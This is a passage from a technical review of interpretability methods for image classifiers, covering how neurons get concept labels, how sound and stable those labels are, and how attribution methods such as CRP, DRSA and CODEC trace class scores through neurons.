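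Mu and Andreas also inspected 128 neurons by hand. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% were polysemantic, firing for at least some unrelated things. One polysemantic neuron had the formula "operating room OR castle OR bathroom". Whether a neuron looks polysemantic depends partly on which concepts the dataset labels. Mu and Andreas concluded that another neuron, with the equally arbitrary-looking formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", detects vertical rails, which the dataset does not annotate.

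When a neuron is polysemantic, its attribution score doesn't show which of its meanings contributed to the class decision, which is a problem when the score is paired with a concept label. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) link polysemantic neurons to superposition, in which single neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated patterns, and describe sparse autoencoders as a promising alternative to interpreting neurons one by one.

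### Better-fitting labels and the model's accuracy

Mu and Andreas tested whether a model predicts more accurately when neurons with better labels are active. For each neuron, they measured the whole model's accuracy on the inputs that make that neuron fire. In the scene classifier, accuracy was higher for neurons with a higher IoU (r = 0.31). In a language model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the correlation was −0.60, so the model was less accurate when its best-explained neurons were active.

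The language neurons that short formulas describe well tend to follow crude rules. One fires mainly when the second sentence contains a word such as "sitting", "eating" or "sleeping". It has a weight of 0.086 for "contradiction" and −0.083 for "follows", so it pushes the model towards "contradiction" when it fires. The label describes this neuron well, and the weights show that the model uses it, but the neuron has learned a quirk of the training sentences.

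Neither correlation measures what the neurons contribute, because accuracy can be high when a neuron fires even if the classifier ignores it. Mu and Andreas didn't remove the neurons in this test. Their result is still a reason not to assume that a clear label is a sign of good reasoning.

### Finding the best formula

Beam search can miss the best formula, because a concept that scores poorly alone may be valuable in combination. With Mu and Andreas's settings, an exhaustive search would take about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations. The guaranteed search by La Rosa and Gilpin avoids checking every formula by separating pixels with a single annotation from pixels with several, such as one marked "car", "wheel" and "red". It can calculate exactly how adding a concept changes the overlap for the first kind, and it calculates an upper and a lower limit for the second. It can then discard families of formulas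 whose upper limit is below the IoU of a formula it has already found.

When concepts overlapped, 10–40% of the labels from beam search were not the best available. So part of what researchers had taken for a neuron's meaning was a product of the search. Even the optimal formula is only the best fit for the given masks at the given threshold. If the dataset has no mask for vertical rails, no search can include them in the label.

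La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, address the missing concepts by letting the user write the list of concepts. A segmentation model that accepts free text produces masks marking where each concept appears in the images, and the usual search for formulas follows. A user who suspects that a neuron detects vertical rails can add them to the list and run the search again. On a scene classifier, formulas based on these masks fitted about as well as formulas based on human annotations. This is encouraging for practical use, though how informative a good fit is depends on how accurate the masks are.

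### Labels for weaker activations

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco describe more than a neuron's strongest activations. Their method collects all of its non-zero activations over the dataset, groups those of similar size into clusters, and finds the best formula for each cluster. A neuron like 136 could then have one label for its high range and another for a lower one. They argue that a single high threshold can make a layer look uninterpretable when it is interpretable at lower activations, or the reverse. They also found that moving the threshold favours some categories of label over others.

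The later open-vocabulary study used five such ranges. With human annotations, mean IoU fell steadily from 0.219 in the lowest range to 0.070 in the highest. This is probably because weak activations cover much more of each image, as do the broad concepts that match them, and two large areas overlap easily. IoU can rank labels within one range, but it can't show which range is more meaningful.

Oikarinen and Weng avoid thresholds altogether. They describe a neuron's activation as a weighted sum of concepts, and part of their formula for neuron 136 is

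activation ≈ 2.78 · P(snowmobile) + 2.60 · P(ski) + 1.97 · P(sled) + …

where P is the probability that the image contains the concept. The probabilities come from class labels or from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. If an image has a probability of 0.9 for "ski" and 0.1 for "sled", these terms predict an activation of about 2.5. To choose the concepts, the method first fits a model that gives most concepts a weight of zero. It then adds the most useful of the remaining concepts one by one, up to ten, and stops early if another concept hardly improves the prediction.

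A linear explanation predicts a neuron's activation for every image, so researchers can compare the prediction with the real activation. They can also replace the real activation with the predicted one in the network, to test how well the explanation preserves the information that later layers use. On this second test, linear explanations scored more than three times as high as the earlier methods that Oikarinen and Weng tested. However, the method predicts only a neuron's average activation over the image, so it doesn't show where in the image the neuron fires.

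Single-concept labels explain a neuron's full range of activations poorly. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers judge which images contain a label's concept, then correlated the answers with the neuron's activations. Even the best labelling methods reached a correlation of only about 0.2, which means that the label accounts for about 4% of the variation in activation between images. Recent methods that use large language models to write labels did no better than simpler ones. The researchers attribute this to labels that are uneven in quality and too specific to the images that activate the neuron most.

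Earlier studies showed human raters only the images that activated a neuron most, which makes a label look better than it is. Judging all the images would have cost about $600 per label. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), an earlier version of the work, explains how the researchers cut this cost about 150-fold. They mostly showed raters images that combined a high activation with a high probability of the concept according to SigLIP, then corrected for the uneven selection. Raters were also wrong about 13% of the time. If a concept appears in 10 of 10,000 images, that error rate produces about 1,300 false sightings and 9 true ones. The researchers therefore combined several ratings using Bayes' rule, starting from the assumption that most concepts are rare.

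### Is the score behind the label sound?

Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether scores fall when a concept loses correct annotations or gains false ones, as a sound score should. IoU passed these sanity tests, but other scores can easily fail them. The table gives the percentage of neurons for which each score fell by more than 0.001.

| Score | Half the annotations deleted | False annotations added |
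|---|---|---|
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Share of firing inputs that contain the concept | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Share of concept inputs on which the neuron fires | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |

Studies that ask people whether a label fits a neuron's top images use the third score. This score never fell when Oikarinen and colleagues added false annotations, so it can't show that a label is too general. Accuracy also fails this test, mainly because most concepts are rare. Suppose a neuron fires on exactly the images that contain a concept, one image in 2,000. Adding an equal number of false annotations lowers accuracy from 100% to 99.95%, which is too little to pass the test, but cuts the IoU from 1 to 0.5.

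A sound score must pass both tests, but passing them doesn't guarantee that a score is sound. The researchers also used neurons whose correct label is known, such as those in a classifier's final layer, and checked how consistently each score ranked correct labels above wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation averaged 0.88, IoU 0.81 and the third score in the table 0.67. IoU probably did worse than correlation partly because it treats a neuron as either firing or not.

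### Does the label survive a change of images?

A sound score can still produce an unstable label if two concepts are almost tied. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured this instability with a bootstrap. They drew 100 new datasets from the original images, allowing repeats, and relabelled every neuron on each one without changing the network.

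| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection: how often the commonest label recurred | 79.2% | 91.3% | 27.8% |
| CLIP-Dissect: how often the commonest label recurred | 66.9% | 51.2% | 53.7% |
| Network Dissection: labels needed to cover 90% of runs | 2.08 | 1.34 | 6.99 |
| CLIP-Dissect: labels needed to cover 90% of runs | 3.11 | 5.93 | 5.61 |

Network Dissection's labels were fairly stable for ResNet-50 and for the vision transformer ViT-B/16. For ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, a neuron's most common label appeared in little more than a quarter of the runs. Labelling a ConvNeXt neuron only once would not reveal this instability.

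Yan and colleagues suggest reporting a set of labels instead of a single one. Their procedure adds labels in order of frequency until the set covers, say, 95 of the 100 runs. They prove a lower limit on the probability that the set contains the right concept, provided that the concept is among the candidates and beats the others by a clear margin. They also prove how close a measured IoU is to its true value. With probability 1 − δ, the error for every concept is at most

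r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n )

where |C| is the number of candidate concepts and n is the number of inputs on which the neuron fires, the concept appears, or both. The true IoU of the winning label is then at most 2r below that of the best label.

For Network Dissection, this guarantee is weak. With 1,200 concepts, 1,000 such inputs and δ = 0.05, r is 0.073, so the winning label could score up to 0.147 below the best one, which is more than a typical IoU value. Guaranteeing a shortfall of no more than 0.02 would take about 54,000 independent inputs, and neighbouring pixels aren't independent. The formula describes the worst case, and the bootstrap results suggest that labels are often more stable in practice.

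Resampling also can't reveal a bias that runs through the whole image collection. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) compared Network Dissection's labels for the same neurons on two collections, ADE20k and Pascal. Of 123 neurons with a strong match in either collection, 69 got very different labels. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one concept, explain few of these changes, because only 7 of the 69 had an IoU above 0.04 with both concepts.

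Switching from ADE20k to Pascal does not change the network, so every neuron keeps the same attribution score on any given photograph, and removing it has the same effect. Yet more than half of these neurons changed their label. If a study finds that the neurons contributing most to "bedroom" are labelled "bed", the finding may therefore hold for one collection of images and fail for another.

An attacker can even choose a neuron's label in advance. *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* (2023) describes an attack that makes tiny changes to the images used for labelling. For one neuron, altering pixels by at most 2 of 255 brightness levels lowered the IoU for "bus" to 0.10, and altering them by at most 3 changed the Network Dissection label from "bus" to "bed", which had an IoU of 0.17. A similar attack on MILAN altered 800 of 36,500 images. Ordinary photographs don't contain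 changes designed this way, so the attack is mainly a concern where someone has a motive to deceive an auditor. It also shows that an IoU of 0.17, which is high for Network Dissection, doesn't rule out a false label.

### Testing a label on new images

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* tests labels on images that were not used to choose them. An image generator makes pictures of the proposed concept, and the test counts how many raise the neuron's activation into the top 1% of its usual values. For one neuron in ResNet-18, the method proposed both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The neuron activated strongly for 26% of the beard images and 98% of the coat images, so the first label is probably wrong.

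For ResNet-50, the average success rate was 45% for Network Dissection's labels, between 55% and 58% for CLIP-Dissect's, and 86% for the new method's. The 86% isn't directly comparable with the others because the new method discards labels with below-average success rates and recalculates the average from the rest, which raises it. Without this step, its average was 73%. The method also excludes neurons whose strongest activations don't stand out clearly from their typical ones, and those are probably the hardest to label.

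The test depends on the quality of the generated images, so a correct label can fail if they are poor. For a classifier trained on satellite images, success rates were lower for every method, and the generated images looked quite different from real aerial views.

A label can also pass a test with generated images and still be incomplete, because, as Oikarinen and colleagues point out, these tests favour labels that are too specific. For their neuron that fires on all dogs and cats, "dog" would get a perfect score. The tests are therefore better at exposing false labels than at confirming that a label is complete. If the "dog" label were used to interpret an attribution score, a high score for this neuron in a photograph of a cat would look like evidence that the classifier had detected a dog.

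### Neurons that respond to an absence

All the methods so far look for something in the image that makes a neuron fire. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, study neurons that fire more strongly because something isn't there. By their definition, a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the neuron's activation:

activation(image with the concept) < activation(same image without it)

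A network can build such a neuron from two parts, a negative weight from a neuron that detects the concept and a positive source that keeps the new neuron active otherwise. Suppose one neuron detects the coat of an Irish setter and another detects the snout of a spaniel, a similar breed. A neuron in the next layer computes

activation = ReLU(1 · coat − 2 · snout)

The neuron detects a setter's coat in the absence of a spaniel's snout. On a photograph of a setter, with a coat value of 3 and a snout value of 0, its activation is 3. If a spaniel's snout also appears, the activation falls to 1 at a snout value of 1 and to 0 at a snout value of 2.

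None of the standard methods would find the snout detector's role in the setter photograph. The photograph contains no spaniel snout, so the concept's mask is empty and no activation can overlap with it. The detector's activation is 0, so its gradient times activation is −2 · 0 = 0. Removing the detector means setting its activation to zero, which changes nothing here. Its influence shows up only in photographs that contain a spaniel's snout, and someone studying how the classifier recognises setters would have little reason to look at those.

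A NOT in a compositional label doesn't show that the negated concept suppresses the neuron. The mask of "NOT snout" covers nearly every pixel in the dataset. If a neuron fires on 0.5% of all pixels and snouts cover 1%, the IoU can't exceed 0.5/99, or about 0.005. NOT is therefore useful only in combination, as in "(water OR river) AND NOT blue"; in Mu and Andreas's example, "NOT blue" alone had an IoU of 0.004. Even in combination, it records only that the neuron's firing area and the blue areas don't coincide. Blue may suppress the neuron, or the neuron may respond to something that brown rivers have and blue ones lack, and both cases can give the same IoU.

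Hesse and colleagues first showed the effect in a small network they had trained to tell whether an image contains a green pixel. The output for "no green pixel" had a positive connection from a detector of red and blue and a negative one from a detector of green. Integrated gradients for that output highlighted the red and blue pixels, although their number carried no information about the class. The green pixel appeared, with a negative score, only when the researchers computed the attribution for "no green pixel" on an image that contained a green pixel. They call this a non-target attribution because it explains the score of a class the image doesn't belong to.

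They then tested networks trained on ImageNet. For each neuron in the final layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a 48×48-pixel patch into a random corner of each. The patch was either random or one that activated the neuron especially strongly or weakly. The table gives the average activation after pasting.

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Most activating patch | Least activating patch |
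|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

In the two convolutional networks, a random patch lowered the activation by about a tenth, while the least activating patch lowered it by 68% and 83%. Both kinds of patch cover part of the image and have unnatural edges, so the content of the least activating patch must have suppressed the neurons. The effect was weaker in the vision transformer, where even the most activating patches lowered the average activation slightly. Patches of concepts that Mu and Andreas's method had marked with NOT lowered the activation about as much as random patches did. VGG19 neurons with such a label had an average activation of 2.51 with the NOT patch and 2.53 with a random patch.

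The experiment shows that some patterns suppress these neurons, but not which patterns. Hesse and colleagues looked at examples and found that features of one dog breed often suppressed neurons that respond to a similar breed. Leonberger features, for instance, suppressed neurons that respond to Border collies. This makes sense for a classifier that has to separate similar classes, but the evidence is a handful of pictures.

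Their clearest evidence that the absence of a feature can decide a classification comes from a skin-lesion classifier trained on images in which every benign lesion had a colourful patch beside it and no malignant lesion did. A common remedy for such a bias is to penalise the network during training whenever its attribution for "benign" falls on the patch. The classifier trained this way recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 17% of those with one. It had learned to treat a missing patch as a sign of malignancy, which the penalty on "benign" attributions didn't prevent.

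Hesse and colleagues then added a second penalty, on attribution to the patch in the "malignant" score. Accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch rose to 43%, and average accuracy on images without patches rose from 77% to 81%, the same as for a network trained without the bias. They consider the bias largely removed. The gap between 88% and 43% suggests that much of it remained, though they don't report the unbiased network's accuracy on images with patches, which would be the fairest comparison.

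A search for concepts that suppress a neuron has to include images that contain those concepts, and it should use activations from before the ReLU. The ReLU turns all negative values into zero, so a neuron that a spaniel's snout strongly suppressed has the same output as one that nothing in the image affected. Hesse and colleagues make this objection to linear explanations, which cover the full range of activations but, in networks with ReLU, are computed only after the negative values have been removed.

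## Separating what a neuron responds to from what it contributes

A neuron that detects round buttons may fire on both a remote control and a laptop, yet raise the "remote control" score in one photograph and lower the "laptop" score in the other. A concept label describes only what the neuron responds to. Researchers have traced class scores back through single neurons and combinations of neurons to find what they contribute.

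### Tracing a class score through one neuron

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), a method from 2023, produces a heatmap for one neuron and one class. It extends Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which starts with a class score and divides it among the neurons of each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels. The amount that a neuron receives is its relevance. LRP divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each input added to the neuron. If input i added zᵢⱼ to neuron j, all inputs together added zⱼ, and the neuron's relevance is Rⱼ, then input i receives

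Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

An input's relevance is the sum of the relevance it receives from all the neurons it feeds. Total relevance therefore stays the same from layer to layer, and the pixels' relevance values add up approximately to the class score.

CRP adds a filter to this process:

1. Start with the score of one class and pass relevance back to the layer that contains the chosen neuron.
2. Set the relevance of every other neuron in that layer to zero.
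3. Pass the remaining relevance back to the pixels.

In a simple example, LRP divides a "dog" score of 6 between a fur neuron, which receives 4, and an eye neuron, which receives 2. Three quarters of the fur neuron's input came from image patch A and one quarter from patch B, while all of the eye neuron's input came from patch A. LRP therefore gives patch A a relevance of 3 + 2 = 5 and patch B a relevance of 1. CRP produces a separate map for each neuron, with values for patches A and B of 3 and 1 for the fur neuron, and 2 and 0 for the eye neuron. The values in each map add up to that neuron's total contribution.

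In the four-neuron network described earlier, neurons 1, 2 and 4 had identical activation maps. Their CRP heatmaps would differ because neuron 1 has no relevance to pass on, neuron 2 has positive relevance and neuron 4 has negative relevance. CRP also keeps positions separate, so it avoids the error that Grad-CAM introduces by averaging over them.

The CRP paper describes a similar case in a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. Four neurons in one layer responded to buttons or keys, and their activation maps partly coincided. For a photograph of a remote control, the two neurons that respond to round buttons had positive relevance, while a neuron for keyboard keys had negative relevance. For a laptop, the signs were reversed. The fourth neuron contributed little to either class but was highly relevant to "typewriter keyboard". A label such as "button" would fit all four neurons reasonably well but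 wouldn't show that the classifier used them to tell these classes apart. The paper shows this for only a few example photographs, so we can't tell how common such groups are.

LRP divides up a score, and the relevance it gives a neuron need not equal the effect of removing that neuron. The basic formula also becomes unstable when positive and negative inputs nearly cancel. For example, if two inputs add 3 and −2.9, the total is 0.1, so they receive 30 and −29 times the neuron's relevance. Practical versions change the formula to prevent this, and the result depends on the setting. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, tried several settings on a network called NFNet. They chose one because its heatmaps looked less noisy, although another identified the important patches slightly better.

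### Images that make a neuron relevant

Researchers often interpret a neuron by looking at the images that activate it most. Relevance Maximization, proposed with CRP, instead selects the images in which the neuron has the most relevance for a given class. The two sets can differ because relevance also depends on how later layers use the activation.

In one case, a version of VGG-16 recognised a photograph of a safe, and the heatmap highlighted a band across the middle where the photograph had a watermark. The images that most activated the main neurons involved showed various white strokes, while those that made the same neurons most relevant showed written characters. One of the neurons, number 361, was also relevant to the classes "whistle", "mop", "screw" and "can opener", whose ImageNet photographs often carry similar watermarks. For "puma" it picked up the animal's whiskers, and for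 "spiderweb" the web.

"White strokes" is a fair label for neuron 361, but it omits that the classifier uses the neuron to detect watermarks in one class and whiskers in another. The developers set the 20 neurons most relevant to the watermark to zero, one after another. These neurons had helped the classifier recognise the safe but weren't decisive, so their high relevance to the watermark didn't mean that the classification depended on them.

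Images chosen by relevance can also make a neuron look more specific than it is. If a neuron responds to all fur, the images in which it is most relevant to "dog" will probably show dogs, because the "dog" score is high for those images. Such images show how the classifier uses the neuron for that class, but the most activating images are a better guide to what the neuron responds to in general.

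A user study tested whether CRP helps people judge what a classifier relies on. The researchers trained one classifier to use a thick black border around the image and another to ignore it, then showed explanations of their predictions to 25 participants per explanation method. Participants who saw CRP heatmaps and example images correctly recognised the border's influence 89% of the time and its absence 73% of the time. The figures were 75% and 53% with Grad-CAM, and 54% and 50% with integrated gradients. The integrated gradients results are close to guessing, although those participants reported the most confidence in their answers. Participants rated the CRP explanations the least clear. The participants knew which feature to look for, which made the task easier than finding an unknown one.

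### What "the same neurons" means after a rotation

CRP and Network Dissection both treat each neuron as a separate unit, but a layer's information can also be described using mixtures of neurons. In the rotation experiment described earlier, replacing each neuron in an AlexNet layer with a mixture of all of them reduced the number of distinct concepts that had a detector by 80%. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) used this experiment to test whether any mixture of neurons is as interpretable as a single neuron. If so, a rotation should change which concepts have detectors but not how many. The drop instead supports the hypothesis that training aligns concepts with single neurons. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops.

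A later stage can undo the rotation exactly, so the layer can still separate classes as well as before. Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a network could learn to use the rotated layer without being given the reverse rotation. They froze the convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes and retrained the later layers from scratch. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with rotated ones, so the rotation removed almost no usable information even though it destroyed most of the labels.

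The number of concept detectors can also fall without an artificial rotation. Zhou and colleagues found markedly fewer of them in a version of AlexNet trained with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations, than in the ordinary version, although accuracy was similar (50.5% compared with 50.0%). They suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for the network's layers to rotate during training.

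A rotation changes attribution scores too. Consider a layer with two neurons, one that fires on dogs and one that fires on grass. The "dog" score is twice the first neuron's activation and ignores the second. On a photograph where the activations are 3 and 1, the score is 6. Rotating the layer by 45 degrees gives two new neurons:

b₁ = (dog + grass)/√2 ≈ 2.83

b₂ = (grass − dog)/√2 ≈ −1.41

To produce the same score, the next layer needs weights of √2 and −√2.

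| | Activation | Weight | Contribution to "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neuron 1 (dog) | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Original neuron 2 (grass) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rotated neuron 1 (dog and grass) | 2.83 | 1.41 | 4 |
| Rotated neuron 2 (grass minus dog) | −1.41 | −1.41 | 2 |

In the original layer, the neuron labelled "dog" supplies the entire score, so the label and the attribution score identify the same neuron. In the rotated layer, no neuron has a clean "dog" label, and two neurons split the contribution. Both versions give the same score for every image. Whether labels and attribution identify the same neurons therefore depends on how a particular network divides its information among neurons, and the answer could differ for another network with identical outputs.

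The original neurons are still real components of the computation because ReLU acts on each one separately, and the drop in labelled concepts is evidence that training gives them a special role. But the network may rely on a concept even when labels and attribution scores don't overlap, because a mixture of neurons can represent the concept well even if none of them has the right label.

### How much of the score one neuron carries

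Chormai and colleagues measured how much of a class score passes through such mixtures. A direction in a layer is a weighted mixture of its neurons, and several perpendicular directions together form a subspace. For a direction u of length 1, the relevance is

R(u) = (u · a)(u · c)

where a lists the neurons' activations and c lists each neuron's relevance divided by its activation. With gradient times activation as the attribution method, c is simply the gradient. If u selects a single neuron, R(u) is that neuron's ordinary relevance. For any complete set of perpendicular directions, the relevances add up to the same total, so a rotation redistributes relevance without creating or destroying any.

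The average neuron is therefore exactly as relevant as the average random direction. For a VGG-16 layer with 512 neurons, Chormai and colleagues report a total relevance of 11.47, averaged over 50 ImageNet classes. That is 0.02 per neuron, and random directions also averaged 0.02. Neurons and random directions do differ in how well they match concept labels, since random directions in AlexNet matched far fewer concepts than its neurons did.

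They also searched for the single direction with the most relevance for each class, using activations from 500 training images. This direction is the leading eigenvector of the average of acᵀ + caᵀ, a matrix that combines the neurons' activations with the output's response to them. Its relevance was 13.63, while the most relevant neuron had 0.97, about 8% of the layer's total. The direction can exceed the total because the remaining directions have negative relevance overall. The evidence for a class in this layer was therefore spread over many neurons, and even a perfect label for the top neuron would describe only a small part of it. However, a mixture of 512 neurons has more freedom to fit than a single neuron, and it has no concept label. The layer is also not the last convolutional one, where single neurons may carry more of the evidence.

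### Neurons grouped by label

A group of neurons with the same label might represent a concept better than any single neuron. Chormai and colleagues tested this by comparing groups that share a Network Dissection label with subspaces chosen for their relevance. For both, they split the explanation of a class score into four parts and made a heatmap for each part, much as CRP does for single neurons.

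1. Each heatmap ranks the 16-by-16-pixel patches of the image by relevance.
2. At each step, remove the next patches on all four lists and fill the gaps from the surrounding pixels.
3. Record the class score as patches disappear, and compute the area under the resulting curve. A lower area is better, because it means that the heatmaps found the important patches early.

Heatmaps also score better on this test when they highlight different places. If all four rank the same patch first, the first removal takes out only one patch instead of up to four.

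The comparison used two VGG-16 networks, one from the TorchVision library and one from the Network Dissection project. For each network, Chormai and colleagues computed relevance with both LRP and an approximation of Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over many combinations of other features. They optimised one set of subspaces, DRSA, to maximise relevance, and produced another, DSA, with the same procedure using only activations.

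| How the four groups were chosen | TorchVision, LRP | Network Dissection, LRP | TorchVision, Shapley | Network Dissection, Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.07 | 3.47 | 2.96 | 2.78 |
| By concept label | 3.36 | 3.03 | 3.30 | 3.03 |
| By activation (DSA) | 3.20 | 2.80 | 2.76 | 2.64 |
| By relevance (DRSA) | 2.81 | 2.53 | 2.52 | 2.45 |

The label groups did worse than the relevant subspaces in every column. They beat random subspaces with LRP but not with Shapley values. However, the Shapley results come from only ten images per class, and the differences are not much larger than the reported error margins.

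The subspaces chosen by activation also beat the label groups in every column, even though Chormai and colleagues found them without using any information about the output. Ignoring relevance therefore can't be the only reason the label groups do worse. Comparing the last two rows gives a cleaner measure of the effect of relevance, which lowers the score by 0.19 to 0.39.

Chormai and colleagues also built the label groups in a way that put those groups at a disadvantage. They gave every neuron a label, without the usual IoU cut-off of 0.04. In the TorchVision network this produced 114 concepts, of which only 51 would have passed the cut-off, so many groups consisted of poor detectors. They then ranked the groups by relevance per neuron. With 512 neurons and 114 concepts, a group has about 4.5 neurons on average, so four typical groups cover about 18 neurons, whereas the other subspaces had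 128 dimensions each and together covered the whole layer.

The result is good evidence that a shared label is a poor way to divide a class decision into its parts. It is weaker evidence about whether the labelled neurons matter, because the experiment removed patches of the image, not neurons.

In a separate demonstration, Chormai and colleagues used a relevant subspace to correct a fault in the TorchVision network. The network recognised cartons partly by the Chinese-character watermarks on their photographs, and one of the four subspaces for "carton" responded to the watermark. The researchers added watermarks to a quarter of the photographs of other objects, which lowered accuracy on a five-class task from about 82% to 76%. Subtracting the subspace's excess relevance from the "carton" score raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, compared with 4.8 points for retraining the last layer.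 They found the subspace without using masks of the watermarks, which Network Dissection would have needed.

### Contribution modes and activation modes

Melander and colleagues compared neurons chosen by contribution with neurons chosen by activation, and checked the choices by removing the neurons. Their method, contribution decomposition (CODEC), first uses integrated gradients, described earlier, to compute each neuron's contribution to the highest class score, and keeps only the positive contributions. It arranges these in a table for each layer, with one row per neuron and one column per image.

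They then trained a sparse autoencoder to rebuild each column from a small number of recurring patterns, called contribution modes. Each mode is a set of neurons that tend to contribute together. They also trained an autoencoder on the neurons' activations to get activation modes, which are sets of neurons that tend to fire together. Neither kind of mode has a concept label, so the comparison concerns firing and contribution in general and doesn't test IoU.

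For each ImageNet class, Melander and colleagues selected the mode whose strength best matched the presence of the class. They then removed an increasing share of the neurons with the largest weights in that mode and measured accuracy for the chosen class and for a random other class. If the selection is good, accuracy falls much more for the chosen class than for the other one. The second class is a control, because removing neurons can disrupt a network in general, which should lower accuracy for both classes.

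In ResNet-50, contribution modes identified the necessary neurons more reliably than activation modes, and removing fewer neurons eliminated recognition of the chosen class. For "black widow", removing 2% of the neurons greatly reduced accuracy for that class but had little effect on other classes. With only the mode's top neurons kept, the network could recognise little besides black widows.

Removing neurons became much more effective between the sixth and seventh of the network's blocks. In early layers, a neuron's positive and negative contributions tended to be large together, so the same neuron supported the class at some positions and opposed it at others. The two became increasingly independent in later layers, so a single positive or negative score summarizes a late neuron better than an early one. At every depth, contributions were concentrated in fewer neurons than activations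 were, so many of the neurons that fire on an image contribute little to its classification.

Removing neurons was less effective in the vision transformer ViT-B, where Melander and colleagues treated each token dimension as a neuron and summed its values over all tokens. Contribution modes still outperformed activation modes, especially in the late layers. In the second half of the network, removing the neurons of an activation mode damaged other classes more than the chosen one.

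This happened even though activation modes matched the presence of a class more closely than contribution modes did. In these layers, the neurons that best indicated a class were not the ones that supported it. Melander and colleagues suggest that some of these neurons suppress the class they represent. They also raise the possibility that adding up tokens is the wrong way to summarise a transformer. Each measurement covered only ten classes with ten images each, and was repeated six times per layer.

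The type of component also mattered. Each transformer block also contains a small feed-forward network. Removing all the neurons in one of these networks lowered accuracy by only about 10%, because the rest of the information bypasses it. In the last blocks, modes from these networks still matched the classes well, but removing their neurons no longer affected the chosen class more than other classes.

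Contributions predict removal effects better than activations do, as expected, because their calculation includes the class score. Melander and colleagues excluded negative contributions from the modes, so the method can't identify groups of neurons that lower a class's score. The removal experiment didn't include a comparison with the neurons that had the largest individual contributions, so it is unclear how much the grouping itself adds.

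### Plausible concepts that don't reproduce the output

Removing neurons can show that they matter, but not that they are enough to explain a class score. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, propose testing whether an explanation can reproduce the model's output. They study methods that automatically find concepts as directions in a network's final layer and assign each concept an importance for each class. The direction represents what the concept responds to, and the importance represents what it contributes to the class score.

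Their test, SURF, predicts each class score by a simple weighted sum:

predicted score for a class = Σ importance of concept × amount of concept present

It then converts the predicted scores into probabilities and compares them with the model's own. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences over all classes. If the model gives 90% to "dog" and 10% to "wolf" but the explanation predicts 50% for each, the error is (0.4 + 0.4)/2 = 0.4.

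To check the test, Kumar and Ahuja started with a perfect explanation, taken from the weights of a ResNet-50's final layer, then randomized parts of it. The error rose from 0 to 0.862 with random importances, and to 0.883 when the directions were random as well. An earlier test still gave a perfect score when the importances were random, because it never used them. It measured only how well the concepts preserved the layer's information, not whether the explanation was right about their contributions.

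They then tested published methods with five concepts per class on a ResNet-50 adapted to 101 kinds of object.

| Method | What it treats as a concept | Same top class as the model | Probability error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | Additive parts of the activations, divided into smaller parts | 90.6% | 0.878 |
| ICE | Additive parts of the activations | 98.9% | 0.628 |
| MCD | Subspaces with several dimensions | 99.4% | 0.426 |
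| HU-MCD | Subspaces found from segmented images | 99.7% | 0.384 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Features that are rarely active | 99.2% | 0.195 |

All five methods usually predicted the right class, but their probabilities were often far off, and CRAFT's error was almost the same as the fully random explanation's. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that most of these methods learn each class's concepts only from images of that class, so the concepts predict poorly for other images.

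A large error doesn't always mean that the concepts are wrong. An explanation can rank the right class first but predict scores so close together that every class gets a probability of about 1%. If the model gives the right class 95%, the error is about 0.94, although rescaling the scores might remove much of it. But scaling can't be the whole problem, because CRAFT's ranking of the classes had a correlation of only 0.07 with the model's. The sparse autoencoder had the highest correlation, at 0.37. Someone who only wants to know why the model chose "dog" over "wolf" may also not need accurate predictions for the other 99 classes.

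SURF wasn't applied to Network Dissection labels, but the same objection holds for them. In the four-neuron network, the three neurons labelled "dog" contribute 0 + 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 of the 2.5 points in the "dog" score. An explanation that mentions only these neurons matches the picture but omits the 40% of the score that comes from the grass.

Kumar and Ahuja reject removal tests as measures of faithfulness, partly because of the unnatural states discussed earlier and partly because setting a concept to zero may not fully delete it and may damage other concepts. These objections also apply to Melander and colleagues' removals, although measuring the effect on other classes helps distinguish a specific effect from general damage. SURF avoids the problem by leaving the network unchanged, but it works only for the final layer, where class scores are weighted sums. It can't yet assess the intermediate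 layers, where Melander and colleagues found their largest changes.

### Linking neurons across layers

A neuron's label and its contribution describe that neuron in one layer, but don't show which earlier neurons made it fire. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) connects neurons across layers into circuits, each meant to represent one visual concept in a given image. For one example image, the method found 20 circuits in ResNet-50.

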